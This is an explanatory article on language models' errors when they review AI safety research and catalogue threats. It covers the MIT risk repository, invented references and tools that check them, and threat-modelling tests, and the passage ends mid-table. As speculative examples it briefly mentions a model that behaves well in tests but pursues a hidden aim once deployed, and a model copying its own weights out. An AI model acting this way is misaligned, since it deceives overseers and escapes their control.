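# Using language models to review AI safety research and catalogue threats: errors and how to check for them

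## Literature reviews, risk catalogues and the tasks given to language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help review AI safety research and list the ways in which AI could cause harm. AI safety is the study of how AI systems could do serious damage and how people might prevent it. Researchers use models mainly because there is so much to read. When one team searched only for classifications of AI risk in April 2024, it found more than 17,000 records. A model can process that many in hours, but it makes mistakes, and some are much harder to notice than others.

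This work produces several kinds of document. A survey describes a field using papers its author has picked, and readers have to trust that choice. A systematic review follows a written protocol for searching, selecting and analysing studies, so that other people can check and repeat the work. A taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting papers, incidents or risks. A threat model sets out who or what could cause harm through one particular system, by which route, and which safeguards stand in the way. A risk catalogue is any organised list of possible harms, and a risk register is a catalogue that an organisation uses to track risks and act on them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that a register should record its scope and assumptions, the methods used to identify risks, and the changes between versions. Without those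 notes, an auditor cannot tell whether a risk is absent because someone ruled it out or because nobody thought of it.

Other people then build on these lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, assembled a large public catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They argue that regulators need such a catalogue to write rules like the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, because the word "risk" in a law has to refer to particular risks. Credo AI, an AI governance company, used the repository to build its own set of controls, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page. Researchers and their funders can use the repository to find gaps. For example, only 3% of the taxonomies in the current edition mention the welfare of AI systems, and Slattery and colleagues suggest using such counts to decide what to study next.

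People who rely on a list of risks tend to overlook the ones it omits. In the announcement by MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), Soroush Pour, who worked on the repository and whose company Harmony Intelligence tests AI systems for dangers, said that without a comprehensive database, evaluators do not know which tests to run and are more likely to miss a risk simply because they have never heard of it.

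### The stages of a review

The MIT repository is a good worked example because people did most of the work and documented their method. Peter Slattery, who led the project, told VentureBeat in *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* that the team wanted a checklist for studying how organisations respond to AI risks, but found the existing classifications "individually interesting and useful, but incomplete", so they set out to combine them.

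After registering a protocol, the team began by searching Scopus, a large database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. Each record had to contain a term for artificial intelligence, a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search returned 17,288 records. Later the team also checked the reference lists of the documents it had kept, looked up newer papers that cited them, and asked their authors and other experts what was missing. A language model can do a small or large part of this work. It can turn a question in ordinary words into a search string. With web access and some freedom, it can also run the searches, follow citations and return a reading list. Without access to a database or the web, it can only offer references reconstructed from its training.

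Next comes screening: deciding, usually from the title and abstract, which records are relevant enough to keep. Two reviewers first judged the same 23 records separately and agreed on 21. They then used ASReview, a program that learns from a reviewer's decisions and keeps moving the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. This is machine learning, but of a much simpler kind than a chatbot, and a person still made every decision. The point of such a queue is that the reviewers can stop early. Theirs was a rule with four conditions:

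- all of the key papers they had named in advance had turned up;
- they had screened at least twice as many records as they expected to be relevant;
- they had screened more than a tenth of the whole set;
- the last 50 records had all been irrelevant.

Together these conditions are meant to catch 95% of the relevant records. The team screened 7,945 records and read 91 documents in full. A language model instead receives the inclusion criteria in words, along with one title and abstract at a time, and labels each record "keep" or "discard". It needs no labelled examples to start, and because reviewer fatigue doesn't limit the screening, it can continue through every record.

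Extraction means copying the items under review out of each document. Slattery and colleagues copied risks word for word into a spreadsheet, with page numbers. One person did this alone for most documents, which the team names as a possible source of error. A language model does the same job when given a document and a list of fields to fill in.

The team classified the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, which means choosing the existing taxonomy that best suits the purpose, trying to place every item in it, changing the categories where items do not fit, and repeating this until nearly every item has a place. They did this twice to produce two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it arises before or after the system is deployed. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of harm. The team built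 it from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, whose six areas had no good place for security vulnerabilities, failures of the AI system itself or races between developers. The final version has seven domains and 23 subdomains. One person coded each risk, and nobody outside the team has yet tested whether other people would classify the risks the same way. A language model can classify risks by reading the category definitions and choosing a label, and the MIT group has since automated this step for incident reports and governance documents.

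Synthesis is the part most readers see. It includes the counts, the comparisons and the prose summarising what the documents show as a whole. Models write this fluently, whether from documents a user supplies or from ones they find themselves. People wrote the repository's synthesis, and the latest version declares only that Anthropic's model Claude gave feedback on the writing.

The repository's team collected only risks that someone had already published. Safety engineers also have to propose new threats, and Ziosi and colleagues describe several procedures for doing so. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take each parameter of a system, apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to it, and ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow. In fishbone analysis, they start from a bad event and work backwards to its possible causes. A language model skips most of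 the procedure unless someone tells it to follow one. It takes a description of the system and returns a list of ways the system could fail or people could misuse it. At the earlier stages, a checker can compare the model's output with a document, but when the model proposes new threats, the checker may have only the system and their own judgement to rely on.

### What the repository contains, and the 30% figure

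The first version of the repository, released in August 2024, drew 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. The team found 21 of the taxonomies through the database search, 13 by following citations and 9 through experts. Experts and the public suggested most of the taxonomies added since then. At least one reviewer checks each suggestion against the original criteria, and a single author extracts and codes the risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). The collection reached 56 taxonomies in December 2024 and 65 in April 2025, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine more in December 2025. The journal version, *The AI risk repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), counts 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies. Many of these risks overlap because the team kept each author's version of a risk as its own entry. The database doesn't give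 the likelihood or severity of any risk, but researchers later took up that question in a Delphi study, which polls experts in repeated rounds.

The most widely repeated finding came from the first version. In its announcement, MIT CSAIL wrote that even the most thorough single framework "overlooks approximately 30% of the risks" found across all the frameworks. The figure is correct, but Slattery and colleagues were counting the 23 subdomains of risk, not the 777 individual risks. The most thorough document, a 2024 study led by Google DeepMind, covered 16 of the 23 subdomains, or 70%, and the average document covered 7. This measure is generous, because a document needed to include only one risk from a subdomain to count as covering it. Even so, a team that relied on the most thorough framework would have had nothing on seven subdomains.

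The figure is also out of date. In the current edition, the best framework covers 20 of 24 subdomains, leaving out about 17%. The average has barely changed, at 8 subdomains. Someone who picks a published taxonomy more or less at random, or asks a model that relies on one, should still expect to miss most of the subdomains.

### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how good a search or a list is. Recall is the share of all the relevant items that it contains; medical researchers call this sensitivity. Precision is the share of the items in it that belong there. Suppose that 50 relevant papers exist on some question, and that a search returns 80 papers, of which 40 are relevant. Then

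recall = 40 / 50 = 80%

precision = 40 / 80 = 50%

Broadening a search usually raises recall but lowers precision, because it finds more of the relevant papers along with more irrelevant ones. The MIT team searched very broadly, and 21 of the 17,288 records ended up in the repository, a precision of roughly one in 820. A broad search is sensible for a systematic review because reviewers can discard irrelevant papers later but can't recover papers the search missed. The breadth also explains why screening takes so much time. Even so, search and screening together found only 21 of the 43 taxonomies in the first version, a recall of 49% measured against that final list. The true figure would be lower if the whole team missed any relevant taxonomies.

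A person can work out precision by reading the 80 papers and counting the relevant ones. To work out recall, they also need the number 50, which includes ten papers that are not among those 80.

The two basic errors in a catalogue are false entries and omissions. A false entry is an item that its source, or the system it describes, does not support. Anyone with time and some expertise can check each entry against its source, which may be tedious, but the list is finite. An omission is a relevant study or threat that the catalogue lacks, and finding it takes information from outside the list.

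The MIT screening nearly missed a key paper. Three of the four stopping conditions had been met, including the run of 50 irrelevant records, but one of the four key papers had not appeared. The program had placed it several thousand records further down the queue, which the team attributed to a bug. When they switched to a different ranking model, based on a neural network, the paper appeared within the first two records. The team knew it was missing only because they had named it beforehand as part of a tiny reference set, a set of items whose correct answer the reviewers already know. They could not have discovered the omission from the records they had screened.

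Other omissions went unnoticed at first. Six of the 13 taxonomies that the team added in December 2024 are dated 2023 or earlier, so they were public before the original search. One, a literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence, dates from 2018.

### Reviewing documents and listing possible threats

A literature review covers a finite set of documents. The MIT team looked for English-language classifications of AI risk that cut across sectors, and excluded theses, book chapters and papers about a single kind of risk. The number of documents that met those criteria in April 2024 was fixed, though nobody knows it exactly, so people can estimate what share of them a review includes. For instance, they can draw a random sample from the rejected records and count the relevant ones, or run a second, separate search and check how far the two overlap.

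A list of what could go wrong has no fixed boundary, so nobody can calculate its recall, the share of all possible threats that it includes. Threats that nobody has thought of can't be sampled to estimate how many are missing. The count also depends on how finely the compiler divides threats, since "criminals use AI for fraud" can be one entry or fifty. New systems, and new uses of old ones, keep adding to the total.

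Records of past incidents are a partial substitute. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asks AI assistants that consult its website to keep reported incidents separate from predicted risks. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that drew public attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. The databases also leave out events without precedent, and Ziosi and colleagues consider how to identify these systematically an open problem. They also repeat a warning from earlier work on risk assessment that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness.

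This makes the repository easy to misread, because it is a review of documents about threats. It could contain every published taxonomy and still lack a danger that none of their authors had thought of. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked risks because their sources did. For example, their first version had 23 subdomains, and by April 2025 they had added a 24th for multi-agent risks, the harms that can arise when several AI systems interact, collude or set off failures in one another. When the team scored the best framework at 70% in 2024, their list lacked that category. A framework that covered all 23 subdomains would have scored 100% and might have had nothing on multi-agent risks.

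## References to sources that do not exist

The simplest false entry is a reference to a work that nobody wrote. A language model that cites from memory generates the reference piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. A common surname, a title in the right jargon and a journal that covers the topic are all likely continuations, even if they don't belong to the same work. The most likely continuation is usually correct for a famous paper with thousands of citations in the training data, but it is often wrong for an obscure paper, and the wrong reference is formatted just as neatly as a correct one.

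Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, measured which parts of a reference models get wrong. They asked nine fairly small open models for references on 50 computer science topics, with no web access, and checked 108,000 results against a public index of scholarly work. When asked for 15 references, no model got the authors right more than 14% of the time. The best model got about 40% of titles right, but only 8% of its references were correct in every field. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then dropped sharply, so longer lists were less accurate overall. The team also trained a simple classifier for each field, such as authors or title, to detect errors from one model's internal activations. Each classifier worked well on its own field but hardly better than chance on the others. Errors in different fields therefore seem to arise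 separately, which would explain why a correct title so often appears with the wrong authors.

*GhostCite* (2026) reports that 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their citations, and that the rate rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. This is a problem for reviews of AI safety research, because much of the literature is only a few years old.

A partly wrong reference to a real work is a smaller problem than a wholly invented one. One paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited a real reasoning benchmark called MuSR but left out two of its authors, added someone else and named the wrong conference. A reader who searches for the title will still find the MuSR paper. A wholly invented reference leads to no source, so the claim it was supposed to support loses that evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100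 fake references from the same conference and counted 66 as wholly invented, 27 as mixing real and false details, and four as using the working identifier of an unrelated paper. Two more were unfinished templates, including one by "Firstname Lastname". The line between a garbled reference and an invented one is blurry and differs between studies.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment. It proposed an AI ethics board, an AI safety institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. Reporters checked the draft's 67 references and found that at least six, or about 9%, were made up, according to News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). They could not establish the exact number. One reference cited an "AI Policy Journal" that the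 reporters could not find. Others cited real journals whose editors said they had never published the articles.

The department responsible first said that "minor referencing discrepancies" did not affect the policy's substance. But on 26 April its minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft, saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the document's integrity and credibility. He said in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) that the most plausible explanation was that the draft included AI-generated citations without proper verification. This is a reasonable inference, but he did not identify a tool in his statement.

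The consequences were large, given that only six references were involved. ITWeb (2026) reported in June that the department had suspended two officials while it investigated, and that it hoped to bring a new draft to Cabinet by November. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the date has since slipped to March 2027, with public comment only after that. The draft containing the six references had already been through human review. Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi said in September he had given "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards. But Malatsi also admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography", words Whitehead (2026) used as a headline.

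The episode shows that nobody checked the references properly, but not that a model wrote the rest of the policy or that the proposals were bad. A safety institute, for example, may be a good idea even if no article about it exists. Any passage that depended on a fake reference has lost its support, but someone would have to trace each fake to the sentence that cited it to find out how much that matters. After the draft came out, ASSAf, the country's academy of science, also called for clearer concepts and more coherent analysis, a criticism that would apply even if every reference were real.

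Medical editors disagree about whether a fake reference discredits the rest of a paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two major medical journals, want publishers to retract any paper that contains one. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, said in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that it depends on the role the citation plays. For a risk catalogue, Resnik's test seems the better way to judge a single entry, but one fake is still a good reason to check every other reference in the document.

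### How common invented references are

Published rates of fake references differ enormously depending on what they count. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million open-access medical papers. About one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a source that didn't exist, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate per reference is far lower. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 4,046 fakes among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers.

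Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took a different approach to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They measured the share of references whose titles matched nothing in the large scholarly indexes. That share was stable until late 2022, so they treated it as the ordinary rate of typos and matching failures, and counted the rise since then as invented references. By August 2025 the excess had reached:

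- 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science;
- 0.21% on bioRxiv, its counterpart in biology;
- 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law;
- 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of published medical papers.

Extrapolating this to the end of the year gives 146,932 invented references in 2025. The rise continued even as AI tools with web search became more common. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references in arXiv submissions got past its moderators, and that 85% of those in bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version.

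The two audits' estimates for PubMed Central differ by a factor of about twenty. Topaz's team found 51 fake references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. It checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of references were fake, against 0.27% for Zhao and colleagues. Topaz's team checked only references with an identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers give a paper). That excluded some 28 million references, probably including a disproportionate share of the fakes. Zhao and colleagues included references without identifiers but never confirmed that any particular reference was fake. If something else made titles harder to match after 2022, their method would count that too. But they checked only titles, so they missed fake references that paired real titles with invented authors.

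Surveys of AI conferences usually count the papers with at least one fake reference. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found fake references in 53 of them, or 1.1%. These papers contained the 100 fakes that Ansari later sorted. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a much higher figure for the same conference, with at least two likely fakes in roughly one paper in twenty. It used a different tool, and its definition of a fake includes real works cited with a substantially wrong author list.

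Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They found references to non-existent sources in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last conference of 2025, the share was 3.7%, and safety and alignment was among the areas with a higher share. These figures are lower bounds, because they only followed up references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences. The organisers started to act the next year, when ACL (2026) announced that its chairs had found non-existent sources in over 100 accepted papers and rejected those papers.

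Field and date also matter, since computer scientists took up language models early and the rates keep rising. But all of these figures describe published or posted papers, after the authors, and often reviewers, had a chance to remove fake citations. A safety team that takes a reading list straight from a model without web search should expect rates closer to those in *GhostCite*, where even the best model invented one citation in seven.

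### The re-audit of 50 AI surveys

In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter, of Bakırçay University in Turkey, wrongly reported that 17% of the citations in 50 recent surveys of language models could not be traced to any source. A safety researcher might start from surveys like these. A reader's question about how the 17% fitted the paper's own breakdown of errors led to a complete re-audit. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdraws the figure and explains what went wrong.

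The first audit read citations from PDF files. Extracting text from a PDF often drops the spaces, so a DOI would run into the words after it. The program then looked up the whole string, found no match and classed the identifier as a hallucination. This error accounts for 116 of the 154 citations classed as broken links. Other "citations" were probably scraps of tables and captions. Worst of all, the program extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 surveys, but the paper reported results for all 50. Those 16 surveys contained 3,079 references, a third of the total.

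For the re-audit, İlter took 9,281 references from the typesetting files of all 50 surveys. Of these, 9,012 were scholarly works that a program could check. The program searched for each one in the DOI system, arXiv and two large indexes, and recorded a failed lookup as "not checked" instead of treating it as evidence of a fake. It verified 8,645 references. Another 41 were real works with a faulty identifier, and the remaining 326 were doubtful cases that went to manual review, for which Claude drafted the verdicts.

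İlter found 13 fabricated references, a rate of 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). They appeared in four surveys, with eleven of them in just two. No one else has independently classified the references, and most verdicts relied on the records the program had found and İlter's own knowledge. Still, the verdicts would have to include a great many mistakes for the true number to be roughly 1,500, as a 17% rate would imply.

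The first audit flagged 939 citations, none of which were fabricated. The new program found at least 652 of the cited works without help. The first audit also missed all 13 fabricated citations, nine of which were in surveys from which it had extracted nothing.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One survey cites "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases", published in *Patterns* in 2022. Schramowski, the listed first author, did publish a paper that year about models' human-like biases on right and wrong, but with a different title and in another journal. The reference also changes the first names of two real co-authors. Another chimeric reference, to a well-known method called Self-Refine, has the correct arXiv identifier but an invented list of authors and a few extra words in the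 title. Anyone who clicks on the identifier will see a real paper about Self-Refine and may well check no further. A program that compared author names caught only two of the nine, partly because it couldn't find the real papers from the altered titles.

A checking tool therefore needs to be checked too, and some of the checks are easy. Counting the references extracted from each survey would have exposed the first audit's worst fault, because every survey should have references. A team can also test the tool by adding a few real references and a few fakes to the list before running it, much as the MIT reviewers named key papers in advance and noticed when one was missing.

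### Automated reference checkers

Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of scanning one conference with a checker at about four cents a paper. Sorting through the false alarms takes much longer than running the checker. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 33 were fake or faulty and 71 were sound.

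| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

In this test about half of the flags were wrong for most tools, even though nearly a third of the references had real problems. The proportion of wrong flags would be much higher in an ordinary bibliography, where fewer references have problems. If a list of 10,000 references contained 14 fakes, about the rate in the re-audit, a tool that performed as RefChecker did here would catch nearly all of the fakes but also flag about 5,000 sound references. The test covered only three documents, and the tools do better when they can read the references cleanly. But larger audits also had to throw out most of their flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of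 computing education research, found 30 fakes among 464 candidates. When Sakai and colleagues checked 2,950 flagged papers by hand, only 10% contained a fake. The share was 5% for papers with a single flagged reference and 77% for those with four or more, so a person with limited time should start with the papers that have several.

Asking a language model whether a reference is real is not a reliable check. The models tested in *GhostCite* judged citations correctly only 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

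Finding a reference in a search engine doesn't prove that the paper exists either. Sakai and colleagues came across a reference to a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a way to get around language models' safety training. Google Scholar listed it as an ACL 2024 paper, and at least two other papers had cited it, but nobody ever published it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries, which exist only because other papers cite them. An author can copy one in good faith without using a language model. It is safer to check that the title, authors and identifier all match those on the publisher's or conference's own page.

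A successful lookup shows that the source exists, but not that it contains what the review attributes to it. Zhao and colleagues think that real papers cited for claims they don't contain are more common than invented papers and harder to detect. Someone has to read the cited paper to find these errors.

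## Threats that the evidence does not support

A threat catalogue can have flawless references and still list threats that don't matter. Suppose a model writes a risk register for a customer-service chatbot and includes an attack that plants false information in the chatbot's long-term memory. The cited paper exists and describes the attack accurately. But if this particular chatbot forgets everything at the end of each conversation, the entry is false. An entry in a register should pass three tests:

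- Source: a reader can find the claim in the cited work, with the same subject, numbers and conditions.
- Mechanism: the entry sets out the steps from cause to harm, and each step is possible.
- Application: the system in question has the components, access and users that those steps need.

A general catalogue such as MIT's doesn't describe any one system, so the application test can't be run until someone copies an entry into a particular system's register. When a model proposes a new threat, there may be no source for the threat itself. In that case, the source test covers only the facts the entry takes from other sources, such as how a component works or what happened in an earlier incident.

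Security researchers already use similar tests to decide which papers to include. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) classifies threats to AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools with some independence. It excludes papers with too little technical detail to establish the mechanism. It also excludes attacks on ordinary language models, even if they might work on agents, unless they involve something specific to agents, such as persistent memory.

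### Speculative and hallucinated threats

A threat can pass the mechanism test even if the harm has never happened. Nobody has observed a speculative threat, but it rests on a stated mechanism and stated assumptions, so people can argue about it and look for evidence. A hallucinated threat depends on something false, such as a made-up incident, a component the system lacks or a step that can't work. The two can read much the same, especially since models write both with equal confidence.

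A catalogue entry might claim that a model will behave well in safety tests and badly once people rely on it. If the model is newly trained, there may be no incident to cite. The entry is still a reasonable speculative threat if it states its assumptions: the model can tell a test from real use, it has an aim that its developers would object to, and hiding that aim helps the model achieve it. Researchers can investigate each of these assumptions. If the entry also says that the model did this in a hospital last year, and no such thing happened, the reviewer should delete the incident and judge the mechanism separately.

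A harder case is the threat that a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to an outside server. This belongs in the register of the model's developer. But many businesses only send requests to a model on the developer's computers, so their own servers don't hold the weights and the entry as written fails the application test for them. They might still be harmed if the developer lost control of the model, but that is a separate threat with its own route and safeguards.

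Sometimes only part of an entry is unsupported. Suppose a model lists loss of control over AI as an existential threat and gives it a probability of 10%. The threat can stay, as a speculative one, if the entry explains how it would come about, but the 10% should be removed unless the entry says whose estimate it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that models' answers averaged 10.2%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A reader who asks several models will therefore see a consensus that doesn't exist among the experts.

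### The Longterm Wiki's 3% claim

The Longterm Wiki is a reference site about AI safety and the long-term future, written entirely by language models. Its creator describes it as early and experimental, and relies heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A basic page costs about $3 to $6, and a nicer one perhaps $10 to $30. The creator warns that Claude estimates many of the percentages and grades, so any number without a citation may be a guess.

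One number in Longterm Wiki's *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content* turned out to be unsupported even though it had a citation. The sentence containing it claims both that "GPT-4 shows a hallucination rate of approximately 3% according to recent benchmarks" and that chatbots in general have rates of 3% to 27% when they summarise documents. A checker has to look up each claim separately.

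For GPT-4, the closest passage in the cited source reports OpenAI's statement that the model is "40 percent more likely to produce factual responses than its predecessor". This compares two models without giving an error rate for either. It would imply a 3% error rate for GPT-4 only if the earlier model were right about 69% of the time, since 1.4 times 69% is about 97%.

The source gives the range of 3% to 27% as an estimate by Vectara, an AI startup that tracks how often chatbots hallucinate in summaries. It therefore supports the second claim, although the wiki presents one company's estimate as a general fact. The model may have taken the bottom of Vectara's range and attached it to GPT-4, but this is a guess.

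The wiki's own checker, which ran on the small Anthropic model Haiku 4.5, detected the mismatch on 3 April 2026 and rated the citation "partial" with 85% confidence. That rating is fair for the sentence as a whole, but a verdict for each claim would be more useful because it would show that one passed and the other failed. GPT-4 may have scored about 3% on some benchmark. If so, an editor could keep the number by finding and citing that benchmark. It is encouraging that such a cheap model detected the problem, though a checker from the same family as the model that wrote the text can make the same mistakes.

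Human experts don't always notice this kind of error. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists to assess a model's answers about papers the scientists had written. They readily spotted wrong or incomplete answers, but overlooked subtle hallucinations and citation errors until they had a list of 20 error patterns to check against. The sample is small, but the result suggests that reviewers should apply written tests to each entry instead of just judging whether it sounds right.

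### Tests on security threats

Most measurements of model-written threat analysis come from computer security, where experts have established categories and can label the right answers. One common method, STRIDE, originated at Microsoft and is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). Analysts usually draw a diagram of how data moves through a system, then consider each category of threat for its parts (*TRACE*, 2026).

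In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) asked models which of the six STRIDE categories applied to each of six known threats to 5G mobile networks, which makes 36 yes-or-no decisions. They tested five models available in early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Perplexity's Sonar. Each model answered with and without worked examples, and with and without web search. The best model averaged 72% accuracy. GPT-4o, Claude and Grok-2 had higher precision but lower recall than Gemini and Sonar.

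Accuracy makes these results look better than they are. With no examples and no web search, the models averaged 63%, but answering "no" every time would have scored 61%, because "no" was the right answer for 22 of the 36 decisions.

Some of the models' "errors" are debatable. In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that manages phones' access and movement. All the models called this spoofing, but the reference answer was only information disclosure, because AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy had classified the threat from the phone user's point of view. It seems harsh to count "spoofing" as a false entry for an impersonation attack, and they acknowledge that their reference answers may not be the only valid ones.

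A follow-up study, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), tested whether specialised training would help, using eight fairly small open models in 52 configurations. Extra training on telecoms or security texts didn't consistently improve the results, and larger models did better but not reliably. Some answers used categories that STRIDE doesn't have, or gave an explanation that contradicted the chosen label.

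These studies start with a threat that someone has already described. In practice, analysts have to find threats in news and technical reports. GPT-4o scored 91% on multiple-choice security questions, against an average of 72% for human experts, according to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026). But GPT-4o did much worse on tasks taken from analysts' daily work at Microsoft. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models with extra security training to decide which of 488 articles deserved further analysis. All four accepted more than 90% of the relevant articles, but only 27% to 40% of the articles they accepted were relevant.

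At these rates, GPT-4o accepted 273 articles when it worked from short descriptions, including 98 of the 99 that the experts wanted. When given the full articles, it accepted 326, including all 99, apparently because the extra text gave it more reasons to accept an article.

The models did worse when they had to match reports to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. At best, 35% of the techniques they named matched the experts' labels, and they found less than a quarter of the techniques the experts listed. In another task, a model reported the identifier of a software change as the fingerprint of a malicious file. A simple text search would have confirmed that the string was in the article, but the article didn't describe it as malware. Microsoft's own system, which checks details against outside databases and uses expert feedback, raised o3-mini's precision on techniques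 from 35% to 42%, so most of the entries were still wrong.

Long documents seem to be part of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested models on 350 real threat reports averaging about 3,000 words. Precision was 76%, compared with 83% to 89% in earlier studies that used single sentences or short paragraphs. A report on one attack often mentions other groups that used the same method, or other attacks by the same group, and a model can confuse these with the attack being reported. AI safety papers also discuss threats that other people have proposed, sometimes to reject them, and a model that extracts "the risks in this paper" may list them all as the paper's own claims.

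### Defences against invented threats

Software can check some entries against the system itself. ThreatForest, a tool built at Amazon Web Services, reads an application's code, proposes threats, breaks each into attack steps and suggests safeguards. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes three defences against invented threats. The tool first records which services and data flows the code contains, and every later stage works from that record. Ordinary program code then rejects any threat that refers to a component missing from the record. Finally, a security expert reviews the list and flags threats that don't apply.

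Leo and colleagues tried the tool on seven sample applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), but didn't measure how often it invented threats. The automatic check only catches structural faults, such as a missing field or a reference to a component that doesn't exist, so a well-formed threat that is wrong will pass. The check also missed some references to nonexistent components, which were the most common defect in the threat descriptions. Presumably a threat can list a real component, which satisfies the check, and then mention a nonexistent one in its description.

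The team also asked the same model to do the whole job in a single request, without the automatic checks. A panel of language models rated the resulting threat descriptions 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.63 for ThreatForest's. ThreatForest produced far more material, with about 240 attack steps per application compared with 87. The ratings deserve some caution because models did the judging, but they don't suggest that ThreatForest's more complex process made individual threats more accurate.

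Every model in these security tests is more than a year old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, so neither 72% nor 35% is a good estimate of accuracy today. Some newer tests don't help much because they don't count false entries. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to analyse two deliberately insecure applications. Its threats covered 65 of the 70 known weaknesses, while a rule-based Microsoft tool covered 39. But a model removed the threats it classified as hallucinated, and the researchers treated the rest as valid even when they matched no known weakness. They reasoned that a system has no maximum number of valid threats. That may be true, but their method can't show how many useless entries an analyst would have to read.

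The kinds of error found in security probably apply to AI safety more than the error rates do. Threats are in some ways easier to check in security, because ThreatForest can look for a component in the code and analysts can compare a file's fingerprint with a database of malware. An entry about what a future model might do has no code to check against, and experts often disagree about the mechanism.

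### A test on AI risks

In *LITMUS* (2026), Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues at IBM tested models on whether a given risk applied to a given AI system. They took 200 cases from a database of real AI incidents and rewrote each as a description of a planned system, leaving out what went wrong. They also had ChatGPT write 120 pairs of a system and a risk that doesn't apply to it, such as unfair discrimination by a lane-changing system that relies only on distance and speed sensors.

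The researchers compared GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with their own tool, LITMUS. LITMUS splits the claim into smaller ones, searches the web for documents on each, and uses them to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Each method judged every pair twice, once with a statement that the risk applied and once with a statement that it didn't.

| Method and wording | Risks wrongly accepted (of 120) | Real risks missed (of 200) |
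|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is a risk" | 32 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is not a risk" | 55 | 0 |
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 33 | 4 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 11 | 23 |

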